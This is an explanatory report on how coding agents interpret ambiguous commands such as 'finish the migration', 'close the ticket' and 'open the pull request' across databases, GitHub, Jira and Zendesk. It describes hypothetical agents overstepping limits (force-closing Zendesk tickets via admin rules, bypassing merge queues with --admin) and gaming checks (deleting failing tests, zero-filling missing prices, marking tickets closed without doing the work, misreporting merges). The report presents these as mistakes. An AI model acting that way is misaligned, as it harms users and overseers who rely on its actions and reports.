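An old Oracle manual, *SQL\*Plus User's Guide and Reference*, describes three stages of starting a database. Starting an instance sets up the memory and the background processes. Mounting associates a database with that instance. Opening makes the database available for normal use.

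An administrator can stop at any of these stages. According to Oracle's *STARTUP* manual, `STARTUP NOMOUNT` only starts the instance, `STARTUP MOUNT` also mounts the database, and `STARTUP OPEN` mounts and opens it. `STARTUP` alone does the same as `STARTUP OPEN`, which is presumably what most people want when they ask someone to start a database.

Oracle tells administrators who are preparing to create a database to run `STARTUP NOMOUNT`, and adds that "at this point, there is no database". In PostgreSQL, by contrast, the cluster has to exist before the server can start. An agent that had learned from PostgreSQL that starting requires existing data would be wrong about Oracle.

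In Oracle, "opening" a database means putting it into a state where it can be used, much like opening a shop, rather than creating or displaying it. An Oracle installation can contain several pluggable databases, which an administrator can open and close separately. node-oracledb's *Starting and Stopping Oracle Database* gives the command `ALTER PLUGGABLE DATABASE orclpdb1 OPEN` and a matching one with `CLOSE`. The surrounding system may be running while the pluggable database that the user needs is closed, so "start the database" could require the agent to open it as well.

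If an Oracle instance is already running, `STARTUP` produces an error. `STARTUP FORCE` avoids the error by abruptly shutting the instance down and starting it again. Oracle recommends `FORCE` only for debugging and error conditions. A user who asks for a running database when the instance is up already has one, and an agent that used `FORCE` would interrupt everyone connected to it.

| System | Launch what exists | Create something new |
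|---|---|---|
| PostgreSQL | `pg_ctl start` | `initdb` for a cluster, `createdb` for a database in a running cluster |
| Docker | `docker start` | `docker run` for a container, and for a database if the data directory is empty |
| Amazon RDS | `start-db-instance` | `create-db-instance` |
| Oracle | `STARTUP` | `STARTUP NOMOUNT`, then the creation of the database |

### Beginning the design

Someone who says "I'll do the login page, you start the database" on the first day of a project probably wants the agent to begin designing the database by deciding which tables the project needs and what goes in them. None of these commands does that. The result would be a file of instructions, like the small example Docker includes, which describes a table of users with an identifier, an email address, a name and a creation date.

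Writing such a file changes no database until somebody runs it, so this reading is the easiest to undo. But it doesn't help a user whose website is down and who wanted the server launched. In an empty project there is nothing to launch, but the agent may still have to choose between designing tables and creating an empty database to hold them.

### A migration as a file, a run and a project

"Finish the migration" is harder, because parts of the work may already be done. Imagine a marketplace website with 10 million listings in one table. The column `price` contains text such as "$12.50" or "$12.50 or best offer". The engineers are replacing it with `price_cents`, which contains whole numbers such as 1250, so that the site can sort listings by price. The work has reached this point:

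- The engineers have added the `price_cents` column.
- A script has copied 8.2 million of the 10 million prices into it and then stopped.
- The website saves every new or changed price in both columns but still displays the one in `price`.
- A migration file that adds an index to `price_cents`, to make sorting fast, is ready but has not run.
- Nobody has written the file that will remove `price`.

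If "the migration" means a file, the agent should write the missing one, but if it means a run, the agent should carry out instructions that already exist. A run belongs to a particular database, so the same file may have run on a developer's laptop but not on the live system. "The migration" can also mean the whole project of replacing the column, including the changes to the website. Such a project can take weeks and involve several files and runs.

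### Expand and contract

The engineers have two price columns on purpose. They are following a pattern called expand and contract, which lets them change a database while people are using it.

A large website runs on many machines, and an update reaches them one after another, so for a while some run the old code and others run the new code. If the engineers replaced `price` in a single step, every machine still running the old code would fail. Instead they first expand the database by adding the new column next to the old one. The old code can ignore the new column.

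Next, the engineers update the website to write to both columns, and then they copy the existing prices. If they copied the prices first, a seller could change a price after the script had passed that row, and the new column would keep the outdated value. Once the two columns agree, the engineers switch the website to reading the new one. When nothing depends on `price` any longer, they stop writing to it and contract the database by dropping the column.

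Teams often wait between these steps. They may keep both columns for a week after the switch in case the new one contains errors. An old column that nothing reads may therefore be there as a precaution, so an agent shouldn't assume that somebody forgot to remove it.

### Five ways to finish

In the marketplace example, "finish the migration" could name any of these operations:

| Operation | State afterwards | How to undo it |
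|---|---|---|
| Write the remaining file | The database is unchanged, and the project contains instructions to drop `price` | Delete the file |
| Run the pending file | `price_cents` has an index, and 1.8 million prices are still missing from it | Drop the index |
| Resume copying | `price_cents` is complete, and the site still reads `price` | Clear the copied values, though they do no harm |
| Switch reads to the new column | The site displays `price_cents` | Switch back, as long as the site still writes to both columns |
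| Drop the old column | Only `price_cents` remains | Restore `price` from a backup |

Someone who says "finish the migration" just after noticing that the script stopped at 82% most naturally means that the copying should resume, while someone looking at a list of the team's unfinished projects more likely means all the remaining steps.

Several of these operations are safe only in the right order. If the agent switched reads now, 1.8 million listings would appear without a price. The engineers could switch back in minutes, but shoppers would have seen the missing prices. Switching back also becomes less useful once the site stops writing to `price`, because the old column falls out of date.

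Dropping `price` is the only operation in the table that destroys information. Even if the copying were complete, the engineers could not rebuild the column from the new one, because 1250 would become "$12.50" even if the seller had written "$12.50 or best offer". Many migration tools let engineers write reverse instructions for each file, but reversing the removal of a column only adds back an empty column. Restoring the whole database from a backup would recover the prices but discard every sale made since the backup, so the engineers would have to extract just that column from the backup.

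Writing the remaining file may not be the most cautious choice, even though it doesn't touch the database, because the new file joins the list of pending files. If the agent then runs everything pending, or the company's deployment system does so automatically, the database drops `price` while 1.8 million prices exist nowhere else.

### What migration tools mean by "complete"

Some migration tools have a command for completing a migration, and a team that uses one of these tools may have a settled meaning for "finish". That meaning differs from tool to tool.

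pgroll, an open-source tool for PostgreSQL, follows expand and contract closely. `pgroll start` adds the new column, copies the existing rows into it and keeps the two columns in step. `pgroll complete` removes the old column. Until then, `pgroll rollback` can cancel the migration, but afterwards it cannot. If the marketplace used pgroll, the copying would be part of "start", and "complete" would be the irreversible step.

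To change a table's structure, Vitess, a system for spreading a MySQL database over many machines, builds a second table with the new structure, copies the existing rows into it and then swaps the two. An engineer can postpone the swap until somebody runs `ALTER VITESS_MIGRATION ... COMPLETE`. If somebody ran that command with 8.2 million rows copied, Vitess would still copy the remaining rows before making the swap. It keeps the old table for a limited time, during which `REVERT VITESS_MIGRATION` can swap the tables back.

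GitLab, a platform on which programmers store and review code, divides large data changes into batches that run in the background. Its developers call running all the remaining batches "finalizing" the migration. In the marketplace example, this would copy the last 1.8 million prices and leave the website reading `price`. GitLab's developers remove old columns in a later release.

An engineer used to GitLab who asks an agent to "complete the migration" may want the remaining rows copied, while one used to pgroll may want the old column removed. The agent can often tell from the project's files which tool the team uses. This narrows the possible meanings, but the user may not have had the tool's command in mind.

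### What counts as finished?

No command completes a project such as moving a program to a newer version of its programming language, so someone has to define the end state, the condition that should hold afterwards. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) needed such a definition to score agents automatically in *MigrationBench*. They collected 5,102 open-source projects written for Java 8, released in 2014, and selected 300 of the more demanding ones for a smaller test. The agent's task was to make each project work with Java 17.

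The researchers write R for the contents of a project, L for the language version and **v** for a set of checks. The function f(R, L, **v**) is true if the project passes the checks under that version. Each project had to pass under Java 8 before the agent touched it, so that the agent would not have to repair old faults as well:

f(R before, Java 8, **v**) = True

The agent then had to find new contents for which the same function was true under Java 17:

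f(R after, Java 17, **v**) = True

The researchers point out that there is usually more than one solution. Two agents can make different changes and both finish the migration. The definition also doesn't restrict the method, so an agent can edit the files by hand or write a program to do it.

Liu and colleagues defined two end states. For a minimal migration, the project must build and pass its tests, its compiled files must carry Java 17's version number, and it must keep the same test methods and at least as many tests as before. A maximal migration also requires the newest major versions of the project's dependencies, the outside libraries it uses.

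The checks on version numbers and tests prevent an unfinished migration from counting as finished. Without the version check, an agent could run the project on Java 17 but still compile it for Java 8, and without the test check, it could delete every test that failed. The checks only approximate what a user would want, because a migration can still break something that no test covers. Another 4,814 projects had no tests, so the researchers put them into a separate collection.

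An agent using Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed the minimal migration for 215 of the 300 projects (71.67%) and the maximal one for 160 (53.33%). That model dates from 2025, so current agents would probably do better on both. The gap still matters for the meaning of "finish", because work can be complete by one reasonable standard and incomplete by another.

The maximal standard is not always the better reading of a request. Developers usually reserve a new major version of a library for changes that can break programs using it, so a company that needs Java 17 by Friday may not want to upgrade its libraries in the same week. If its engineers say only "finish the Java migration", an agent that upgrades everything has done more than they intended, like one that drops `price` as soon as the copying is done.

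*JMigBench* (2026) tests success differently. It pairs individual Java 8 functions with versions that people migrated to Java 11, and compares the model's output with the human version. This shows in detail how well a model updates code. But a migration can have many correct results, so the model's output may differ from the human version and still be right. A project can also fail to build after every function is updated if its configuration files still specify Java 8.

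Liu and colleagues' approach would also suit the marketplace. A minimal end state might be that every price in the old column has a matching value in the new one and that the website reads the new column. A maximal end state would add that `price` no longer exists. The minimal check needs care because a listing that says only "make an offer" has no number to copy. An agent that filled those gaps with zeros could pass a check for missing values but advertise the items as free.

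### "Was copying" does not mean "copied"

An agent also has to know how much of the work is already done, and it may learn this from a colleague's note. "I was copying the prices into the new column" leaves open whether all the prices were copied, whereas "I was running in the park" implies that the speaker did run. Linguists call this contrast the imperfective paradox. An action with a natural end point, such as copying a list or building a house, can be under way without reaching its end.

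*The Imperfective Paradox in Large Language Models* (January 2026) tests whether models respect the difference. The test used 100 verbs that have an end point and 100 that don't, each in one description of an action in progress and one of an interrupted action, for 400 items in total. The model read a description such as "The carpenter was building a gazebo" and judged whether "The carpenter built a gazebo" was true, false or unknown. The instructions told it to reason strictly and not to rely on common sense, so the correct answer here was "unknown".

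The test covered seven open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Six answered that the carpenter had built the gazebo, or gave the equivalent answer for other verbs, 94% to 100% of the time. The seventh, Qwen2.5-7B, did so 53% of the time. The six were almost always right that people who "were running" had run, but apparently only because they treated every action in progress as one that had happened.

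The interrupted actions are closer to the script that stopped after 8.2 million rows. In one item, a storm destroys the gazebo's frame before the roof is on, so the claim that the carpenter built the gazebo is false. The seven models still accepted such false claims between 46% and 75% of the time. They did worst with verbs of creation, a group that includes "build", "code", "upload" and "download".

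Larger models did much better on the actions that were simply in progress. Within the Qwen2.5 family, models wrongly inferred completion 100% of the time at 1.5 billion parameters, 53% at 7 billion, 61% at 14 billion, 9% at 32 billion and 16% at 72 billion. On the interrupted actions, the two largest models answered correctly only 53% and 43% of the time, although some of their errors may have been the cautious answer "unknown".

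When the researchers stated the linguistic rule in the prompt, Llama-3.1-8B's rate of wrongly inferring completion fell from 98% to 45%, while Mistral-7B's fell only from 97% to 94%. They also asked the models, before answering, to list three ways the action might have failed. Llama then stopped inferring completion altogether, but it also never accepted that athletes who "were running" had run. An agent with a similar instruction might doubt finished work and redo it.

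These results are weak evidence of how often a current agent would make such a mistake. The models were small by today's standards, and the sentences were short, isolated and all in English. The researchers took the correct answers from linguistic theory and did not measure how people answer. In conversation, people may well assume that a carpenter who was building a gazebo finished it, unless they hear otherwise.

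The test also gave the models nothing to inspect. An agent working on the marketplace can count the listings that have a price in the old column but not in the new one, and a count of 1.8 million would show that the copying is unfinished, whatever the colleague's note said. The inference becomes dangerous if the agent takes the note as proof that the copying is done and drops `price` without checking.

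## What do "close the ticket" and "open the pull request" ask for?

A ticket's status informs colleagues, but it can also mislead them. They normally take "closed" to mean that nobody needs to work on the ticket any longer. Someone who tells an agent to "close the ticket" may want it only to change the status, or to do the work first so that the new status is true.

### Changing the record or doing the work

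Suppose ticket 10 at an online bookshop reports that discount codes fail at the checkout. When a developer says "close ticket 10", whether the agent should also fix the fault depends mainly on whether somebody has already fixed it. But if the shop has decided to stop offering discount codes, the agent should close the ticket without fixing anything and record why.

Details in a request can suggest whether the user wants the faults repaired or only the records changed. The deadline in "close tickets 10, 11 and 12 by Friday" suggests that the user expects repairs, because changing three records takes seconds. "Close everything older than two years" sounds like a request to tidy up the records, since few users would want an agent to start repairing hundreds of forgotten faults.

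If the user wanted a repair and the agent only changes the status, the ticket disappears from the list of open work while customers still can't use their codes. Colleagues have little reason to look at a closed ticket, so the mistake may last until somebody complains. The opposite mistake, changing the code when the user only wanted the status changed, is easier to notice because nobody expected the code changes. It can still waste a lot of time, especially if the shop is about to remove the feature.

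### GitHub: one button for finished and abandoned work

GitHub, a website where programmers store and review code, calls its tickets issues. According to GitHub's *Closing an issue*, people can close an issue when they have fixed a bug or acted on feedback, or to show that they don't plan to do the work. So the close button fits all three situations at the bookshop.

The reason for closing shows the difference. GitHub's command-line tool closes an issue with `gh issue close`, and *gh-issue-close* (2026) lists "completed", "not planned" and "duplicate" as possible reasons. If the developer has repaired the discount codes, the reason is "completed", and if the shop has dropped them, it is "not planned". GitHub doesn't require a reason, so an agent can close the issue without working out which one applies. The status would be correct, but a colleague who later counts the faults the team fixed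 could get the wrong number.

"Close" has a narrower meaning in the description of a pull request. GitHub's *Linking a pull request to an issue* lists nine keywords, three forms each of "close", "fix" and "resolve". If the description contains "Closes #10", GitHub closes issue 10 when somebody merges the pull request. All nine keywords have the same effect, so GitHub treats "close" like "fix" here, although the close button can also be used on an issue that nobody has fixed.

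An agent can use these keywords to do the work without changing the issue's status itself. It repairs the fault, creates a pull request that contains "Closes #10", and stops. The issue is still open when the agent reports back, as it should be, because customers don't have the repair yet. If the agent also closed the issue by hand, it would be announcing a repair that its colleagues had not accepted.

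The keywords work only when the pull request targets the default branch, which is usually the project's main copy of the code; other branches are parallel versions. If the bookshop first merges changes into a branch for testing, issue 10 stays open. GitHub also seems to match any keyword followed by a number, so a description that says "this does not fix #10" would presumably close the issue.

Some teams don't want merging a pull request to close the linked issue automatically. In April 2025 GitHub added a setting that turns this off, and GitHub's *Users can now choose whether merging linked pull requests automatically closes the issue* (2025) explains that many teams still have testing or follow-up steps after a merge. On such a team, the work of a ticket includes those steps. An agent told to close the ticket would have to come back after the merge, or leave the last step to a person.

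### Jira: a status and a resolution

In Jira, Atlassian's ticket-tracking system, closing a ticket can involve two fields. The status shows where the ticket is in the team's process, and the resolution records why it ended. Atlassian's *What is a resolution in Jira?* gives the example of a software team whose "Done" status can go with the resolution "Fixed", "Won't Fix" or "Can't Reproduce".

Teams can define their own statuses, so there may be none called "Closed". Atlassian's *Configure resolutions in a Jira workflow* mentions "Won't do" and "Cancelled" as other final statuses. An agent told to close a ticket has to find out which of the team's statuses are final and which one fits the ticket.

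Changing a ticket's status may not be enough to close it. Atlassian's *Best practices on using the "Resolution" field in Jira Cloud* explains that Jira treats a ticket as resolved when its resolution field has a value, whatever its status. A ticket in "Done" with an empty resolution field still appears in the filter for open issues and is missing from the reports on resolved ones. A ticket that somebody is still working on can also appear crossed out on the team's board if its resolution field has a value.

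Agents are more likely than people to leave the resolution empty. A team can set up Jira to show a screen for entering a resolution when someone moves a ticket to "Done" on the website. An agent usually works through Jira's API, where the screen doesn't appear. Atlassian advises teams to send the resolution with the status change and to add a rule that enforces this.

The agent also needs to choose the resolution carefully. Jira counts a ticket as resolved whenever its resolution field isn't empty, even if the agent selects a resolution that an administrator has named "Unresolved".

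A third condition applies to teams that plan their work in sprints, which are short periods with a fixed list of tasks. The community article *What Makes an Issue Done, Resolved, or Completed?* explains that Jira counts a ticket as completed for the sprint only if it is in the last column of the board, so a ticket can be resolved but not completed. Someone who says "close the ticket" probably wants it to count as finished everywhere, but may be thinking only of the board.

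### Zendesk: nobody can press "Closed"

Companies use Zendesk to answer customers' requests. Zendesk's *About the ticket lifecycle and ticket statuses* calls the employees who do this "agents", but this report uses "support staff" to avoid confusion with software agents. After sending a customer a solution, support staff set the ticket to "Solved", but they cannot set it to "Closed". By default, Zendesk closes a ticket four days after somebody marks it as solved. If an administrator switches this rule off, Zendesk closes the ticket after 28 days.

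The delay gives the customer time to object. A reply to a solved ticket reopens it, while a reply to a closed one creates a follow-up ticket that refers to the old one. According to Zendesk's *Creating and updating tickets*, a closed ticket can't be reopened through the API either.

A support manager who says "close the ticket" therefore almost certainly means "mark it as solved". An agent that looked for a "close" command would not find one, and might report that it can't do what the manager asked. A more resourceful agent with administrator rights could do more harm, because Zendesk allows automatic rules to close tickets and the agent could write one that closes this ticket immediately. The ticket would then be "Closed", as the manager said, but the customer would have lost the four days in which a reply reopens it.

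A Zendesk ticket's status name doesn't always show whether the ticket is closed. A company can create its own version of "Solved", such as "Refund processed", and a ticket keeps that label after it closes. "Solved" means only that the support staff submitted a solution, so the customer may still have the problem. An agent that marks a ticket as solved before anyone has written to the customer has changed the record without doing the work.

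"Open the ticket" is also ambiguous in Zendesk. It can mean creating a ticket, displaying one, or moving one from "Pending" back to "Open", the status of a ticket that is waiting for the support staff to act.

### Four ways to open a pull request

GitHub has a separate command for each of the likely meanings of "open the pull request":

| Meaning | Command | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Create it | `gh pr create` | A new proposal appears in the project, and colleagues may receive requests to review it |
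| Display it | `gh pr view` | Nothing |
| Reopen it after somebody closed it | `gh pr reopen` | The old proposal is active again |
| Mark a draft as ready for review | `gh pr ready` | People can merge the proposal, and the owners of the affected code receive requests to review it |

Pustejovsky's account of "open" would lead one to expect this range, and GitHub's documentation uses the verb in more than one way. In GitHub's *Pull requests*, "when you open a pull request" refers to creating one. GitHub's *gh pr view* describes an option to "open the pull request in a web browser", which means to display it. An agent that searched the documentation for the phrase would find both meanings.

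Creating a pull request requires several decisions that "open the pull request" leaves out, including the title, the description and the branch that should receive the changes. It can also involve uploading code. According to GitHub's documentation for *gh pr create*, the tool prompts the user to choose where to upload the branch if it is not fully on GitHub. The `--dry-run` option prints the details instead of creating the pull request, but it may still upload changes. An agent that used it only to preview the result could make unfinished code visible to others.

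People also say "open a pull request" when they mean opening the form for its title and description. The command `gh pr create --web` opens this form in the browser for the user to submit. That suits a user who wants to write the description themselves. A user who expected the agent to do everything may leave without submitting it and discover later that the pull request doesn't exist.

"Open" is also ambiguous for drafts, which are pull requests that their authors want to show to others before they are finished, and which nobody can merge. GitHub's *Changing the stage of a pull request* gives advice to people who "accidentally opened a pull request instead of a draft", as if a draft were not yet open. But the only state filters in GitHub's API for listing pull requests are "open", "closed" and "all", and drafts fall under "open". If a user says "the tests pass now, open the pull request"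 and a draft exists, `gh pr ready` is probably the right command, but an agent that considered the draft already open would do nothing.

GitHub's *gh pr ready* also describes an `--undo` option that turns the pull request back into a draft, on subscription plans that support it. But colleagues may already have seen the review request and started reading, and anyone already receiving notifications about the pull request continues to receive them.

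GitHub's `gh pr reopen` requires the pull request's number, URL or branch, whereas `gh pr view` and `gh pr ready` default to the pull request for the user's current branch. Reopening is the least likely meaning of "open the pull request" unless somebody has recently closed it, and a user who wants it reopened will often add "again".

### "A" and "the"

"Open a pull request" usually means creating one, while "open the pull request" is more likely to mean displaying an existing one. "A" typically introduces something new to the conversation, and "the" signals that the listener can tell which thing the speaker means. If two colleagues have been discussing a pull request all morning, "the pull request" refers to that one.

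However, a listener can often identify something that doesn't exist yet. An editor can say "send me the review by Friday" to a critic who hasn't started writing it, and the critic knows which review the editor means because the assignment included one. Similarly, someone who hears "I got into the car, but the engine was dead" knows which engine is meant, though nobody has mentioned one before, because cars have engines. Linguists call this kind of inference bridging.

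When a team puts every code change through a pull request, a pull request predictably follows a change, just as a review follows an assignment. "Fix the discount codes, run the tests and open the pull request" is therefore a request to create one, even though "the" can suggest that it already exists. An agent that looked only for an existing pull request might display an unrelated one or report that there was nothing to open.

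"A" can also mislead, because it sometimes refers to an existing pull request. "Open a pull request from last month and copy its format" asks the agent to display an old one. "Open a pull request for me to review" could ask for a new proposal or for one already in the queue. Many people leave out the article when they type quickly, as in "open PR for checkout fix", and people whose first language has no articles, such as Russian or Chinese, may not choose between "a" and "the" as a native speaker would.

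The word "the" helps to choose between readings of a command only when one reading asks for the target to be created. It doesn't help decide whether "close the ticket" includes the repair, because the ticket already exists on both readings.

### Starting and finishing a pull request

People write, review and merge pull requests, and a user may want the agent to start or finish any of these activities. "Start on the pull request" may mean writing the code that will go into it, or reviewing code that a colleague has written. "Start on" suggests writing less strongly here than it does with scripts, since a reviewer with five pull requests to read can just as naturally start on the first one.

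"Finish the pull request" can mean completing the code, completing the review, or merging, and the end point may be unclear even when the agent is writing the code. GitHub's *Merging a pull request* notes that nobody can merge a draft, and that a project may require reviews or automatic checks before a merge. To merge a half-written draft, the agent would have to write the remaining code, mark the draft as ready, wait for a colleague's approval, and then merge. A user who wanted only the code would be unpleasantly surprised to find it merged.

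An agent reviewing a pull request must choose how to end its review. GitHub's *About pull request reviews* lists three options: comment on the changes without approving or rejecting them, approve them for merging, or request changes that the author must make first. "Finish the pull request" doesn't specify which, so even after reading every line, the agent may not know whether the user wanted its opinion or its approval. Approval could be the last thing a project needs before it merges the changes automatically, so commenting is safer unless the user has asked for a decision.

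### Closing and merging

GitHub's *Closing a pull request* tells users to close a pull request without merging when its changes are unnecessary or when another branch offers a different solution. The "Close pull request" button and the `gh pr close` command both close without merging, so on GitHub "close the pull request" means rejecting or withdrawing it. Merging has a separate button and command, `gh pr merge`.

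In conversation, the distinction between closing and merging is less clear. A colleague who has just approved a pull request and says "great, let's close this one" probably wants to merge it. GitHub's filter for pull requests may encourage this use, because it has no separate value for merged ones, so a list of closed pull requests includes both merged and rejected ones.

On some projects, closing a pull request is part of accepting the change. Valentin Udaltsov, a contributor to the programming language PHP, complained on its developers' mailing list that the project closes many pull requests whose code it has accepted, which makes the work look rejected to outsiders. Another developer, Gina P. Banyard, replied that PHP's maintainers apply a bug fix to the oldest affected version first and then carry it over to newer ones, sometimes with changes, which GitHub's merge function can't do. They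 therefore add the code themselves, with a line in the commit message that makes GitHub close the pull request.

An agent working on PHP that is told to "close the pull request" might therefore have to add the fix to several versions first. If it only ran `gh pr close`, the maintainers would lose track of the fix, and `gh pr merge` would bypass their procedure.

A pull request closed by mistake is usually easy to reopen with `gh pr reopen`, although its author may already have taken the closure as a rejection. Reopening it is harder if the agent also deleted the branch, which GitHub's *gh pr close* offers as an option. A mistaken merge changes the code everyone else builds on. It may also close the linked issues, and at companies that release every merged change automatically, customers may be using the new code within minutes. GitHub (2026) lists a `gh pr revert` command for such cases,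 but reverting the code doesn't undo effects such as an order that a customer placed at the wrong price.

`gh pr merge` doesn't always merge at once. Some projects have a merge queue, which takes approved pull requests in turn. GitHub's *gh pr merge* explains that for these projects the command adds the pull request to the queue or, if the required checks have not passed, arranges for GitHub to merge it later. An agent that reports "merged" as soon as the command succeeds could therefore be wrong. An agent might also use the `--admin` option to skip the queue, but a user who says "finish the pull request" has not asked it to override the project's rules.

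### Author, reviewer or release manager

Knowing the role of the person giving the command was little help in interpreting "finish the script", but it helps more with pull requests because people in different roles do different things to them. The release manager in the table below decides which changes go into the next version of a product.

| Command | From the author | From a reviewer | From a release manager |
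|---|---|---|---|
| "Open the pull request" | Create it, or mark the draft as ready | Display it | Display it, or reopen it for this release |
| "Start on the pull request" | Write the code | Read the changes | Check whether it is fit for release |
| "Finish the pull request" | Complete the code and answer comments | Submit the review | Merge it |
| "Close the pull request" | Withdraw it | Reject it | Merge it, or drop it from the release |

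These are guesses based on what each person's job involves, and no experiment supports them. But GitHub's rules exclude some readings. According to GitHub's *Approving a pull request with required reviews*, authors cannot approve their own pull requests, so an author who says "finish the pull request" can't be asking the agent to approve it from the author's account.

The same page extends the rule to GitHub's coding agent, Copilot, so a person who assigns Copilot a task cannot approve the resulting pull request. GitHub in effect treats that person as a co-author, and it is sensible to read commands the same way. Someone who asks an agent to write a change and later says "finish the pull request" is speaking as an author of that change, even if the agent wrote every line.

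A person's role depends on the pull request. A developer may write one and review another, and on a small project one person may write, release and occasionally review everything. What the author means by a command also changes as the work progresses. Once colleagues have approved the code and the checks have passed, the author has nothing left to write, so "finish the pull request" from the author most likely means "merge it".

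The meaning of "close the ticket" also depends on the speaker's role. A customer who writes "please close my ticket" to a support agent has either solved the problem or given up on it, and wants no further work. A manager who forwards the same ticket to a coding agent and writes "please close this" probably wants the fault repaired. On GitHub, people can close issues they opened, but they need additional permission to close other people's issues in an organization's project.

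## How do conventions, tools and system state settle the operation?

The speaker's role narrows the meaning of "open the pull request", but an agent often has better evidence, because it can check whether a pull request exists. It can also consider how the team uses the word "open", what the user is trying to achieve and what the available commands do. One way to combine this evidence is:

1. List the operations that the words could name.
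2. Check the system and remove the operations that its current state makes impossible.
3. Weigh the others by how this team, or the software it works with, normally uses the words.
4. Adjust the weights to the goal that is evident from the conversation.
5. Read what the likeliest command does, and compare its effects with the end state the user wants.

This reconstructs how an agent, or a person checking its work, could justify a choice. It doesn't describe what happens inside a language model.

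An agent should rule out only operations it couldn't reasonably make possible, such as reopening a pull request that nobody has closed. An operation with an unmet precondition may still be what the user wants. For example, PostgreSQL's `createdb` fails while the server is down, but the agent can start the server and then create the database.

### Four states of a pull request

Suppose a developer at the online bookshop has fixed the discount codes on a separate branch and writes, "The tests pass now. Open the pull request." The agent can list the branch's pull requests, including closed ones, without changing anything.

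The weights below are invented. "Usage" is how readily this team would use the phrase for an operation when that operation is possible. "Goal" is how well the operation fits the remark about the tests, which suggests the developer wants colleagues to look at the repair.

| Operation | Usage | Goal | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Create | 6 | 3 | 18 |
| Mark a draft as ready | 4 | 3 | 12 |
| Reopen | 3 | 3 | 9 |
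| Display | 3 | 1 | 3 |

The state of the system determines which of these operations compete. GitHub rejects a second pull request from the same branch into the same target while one is open, and a draft counts as open. Dividing each product by the total for the possible operations gives these shares:

| State | Create | Mark as ready | Reopen | Display |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None exists | 100% | | | |
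| A draft exists | | 80% | | 20% |
| One is closed | 60% | | 30% | 10% |
| One is already open | | | | 100% |

If no pull request exists, the agent should create one. If one is already open, colleagues can look at it, so the agent can reply with a link. But if the newest changes are still only on the developer's laptop, colleagues would be reading old code, and the agent needs to upload the changes. Uploading is not among the four operations. Comparing the result with the desired end state can reveal a missing operation like this.

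If a draft exists, marking it as ready is the better reading, mainly because of the remark about the tests. Without that remark, the products would be 4 and 3, making the two readings almost equally plausible.

If the pull request is closed, the command could still mean displaying it, reopening it or creating a new one. Displaying it fits the remark about the tests poorly, so the choice is mainly between the other two. Reopening it brings back the earlier comments, while creating a new one starts an empty discussion. A developer who closed it by accident would want it reopened, but one who has rewritten the code after a rejection may prefer a fresh start. The comments on the closed pull request often show which of these happened, so the agent should read them before it considers asking the user.

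The multiplication resembles Lapata and Lascarides's calculation for "finish the script", but theirs used no information about the particular script. The calculation here also needs different counts, which must show how often people say "open" to mean "reopen" when there is something to reopen. A team that searched all its old messages would rarely find "open" used this way, because few pull requests are closed and then wanted again.

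Now suppose the developer had written "I can't remember what I changed. Open the pull request." Displaying the pull request fits this goal much better, so we might give displaying a goal weight of 6 and each of the other operations a weight of 1. Displaying then gets 82% if the pull request is a draft and 67% if it is closed.

If no pull request exists, creating one still gets 100%, because it is the only reading left. But its product is only 6, compared with 18 for displaying one, the reading the agent has removed. The developer evidently believes that a pull request exists. Perhaps it belongs to another branch, or the agent is looking in the wrong project. An agent that took the last remaining candidate would open a pull request that nobody asked for. When the state rules out the most likely reading, the agent has more reason to doubt that it is looking in the right place than to accept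 the next reading.

### Approved verbs

An agent usually has to estimate how a team uses its verbs, but some software has a written vocabulary. In PowerShell, Microsoft's command language, a command's name consists of a verb and a noun, as in `Start-Service`. Microsoft publishes a list of approved verbs and, for many of them, synonyms that programmers should avoid:

| Verb | Meaning | Synonyms to avoid |
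|---|---|---|
| New | Create a resource | Create, Generate, Build, Make, Allocate |
| Start | Initiate an operation | Launch, Initiate, Boot |
| Open | Make a resource accessible, available or usable | None listed |
| Close | Make a resource inaccessible, unavailable or unusable | None listed |
| Complete | Conclude an operation | None listed |
| Submit | Present a resource for approval | Post |
| Remove | Delete a resource from a container | Clear, Cut, Dispose, Discard, Erase |

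Under these rules, a command to launch a database would begin with `Start`, and a command to create one would begin with `New`. Programmers following the list should also use `Invoke` for a command that waits until the work ends, and `Start` for one that sets the work going and returns. By that convention, an agent that starts a data import doesn't have to wait for the last record to arrive.

"Complete" is less helpful, because its definition doesn't determine which step concludes the marketplace migration.

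PowerShell's "Open" conflicts with GitHub's. No standard PowerShell commands for pull requests exist, but a programmer who followed the list might name them like this:

| Operation | PowerShell name | GitHub command |
|---|---|---|
| Create | `New-PullRequest` | `gh pr create` |
| Display | `Show-PullRequest` | `gh pr view` |
| Mark a draft as ready | `Submit-PullRequest` | `gh pr ready` |
| Reopen | `Open-PullRequest` | `gh pr reopen` |

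In GitHub's documentation, "open a pull request" usually means create one. An agent that applied PowerShell's definition of "open" would look for a closed pull request to reopen. GitHub's use of "close" also conflicts with PowerShell's definition, because closing an issue doesn't make it inaccessible or unusable. People can still read it and comment on it.

The boundaries of "Open" were unclear from the start. When Microsoft was considering the verb for its list, the proposed description included making something visible, which "Show" now covers. The proposal listed files, doors, mailboxes and accounts as things one can open, but opening an account normally creates it, which belongs under "New".

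Google's design rules for programming interfaces have a much shorter set of standard verbs: Get, List, Create, Update and Delete. Designers add others, such as "cancel", where none of these fits. PowerShell prescribes "New" and "Remove" instead of "Create" and "Delete", but this difference is harmless because an agent can translate one word into the other. A conflict like the one over "open" is more dangerous because both vocabularies contain the word, so an agent may not notice that it needs translating.

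Written vocabularies also do little to settle the operation. According to Microsoft's *Get-Verb*, commands with unapproved verbs still run, and a user who imports them only gets a warning. Even if every programmer followed the list of approved verbs, it would cover only the names of commands, not what people type to an agent. For example, PowerShell administrators, like other people, say "open a ticket" when they mean "create one".

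A project's own instructions are better evidence, because the people who give the commands, or their colleagues, wrote them. Many coding agents start a session by reading a text file from the project folder, often named `AGENTS.md` or `CLAUDE.md`. The bookshop could write there that "close the ticket" means to repair the fault and create a pull request that closes the ticket when merged.

Some instruction files come from a toolmaker rather than the team. Madden (2026), in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, describes "skills", files that version 8 of the database tool Prisma installs in a project to teach agents its workflow. They help agents find the right command, but they use Prisma's vocabulary, which may differ from the team's.

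### How tools reach the model

Many agents get their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting language models to other software. According to Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the program that runs the agent requests a list of tools from a server. The server returns each tool's name, a description in ordinary language and a schema specifying the inputs, or parameters, it accepts. The program passes this information to the model. When the model chooses a tool and fills in the inputs, the program sends the call to the server and gives the model the result.

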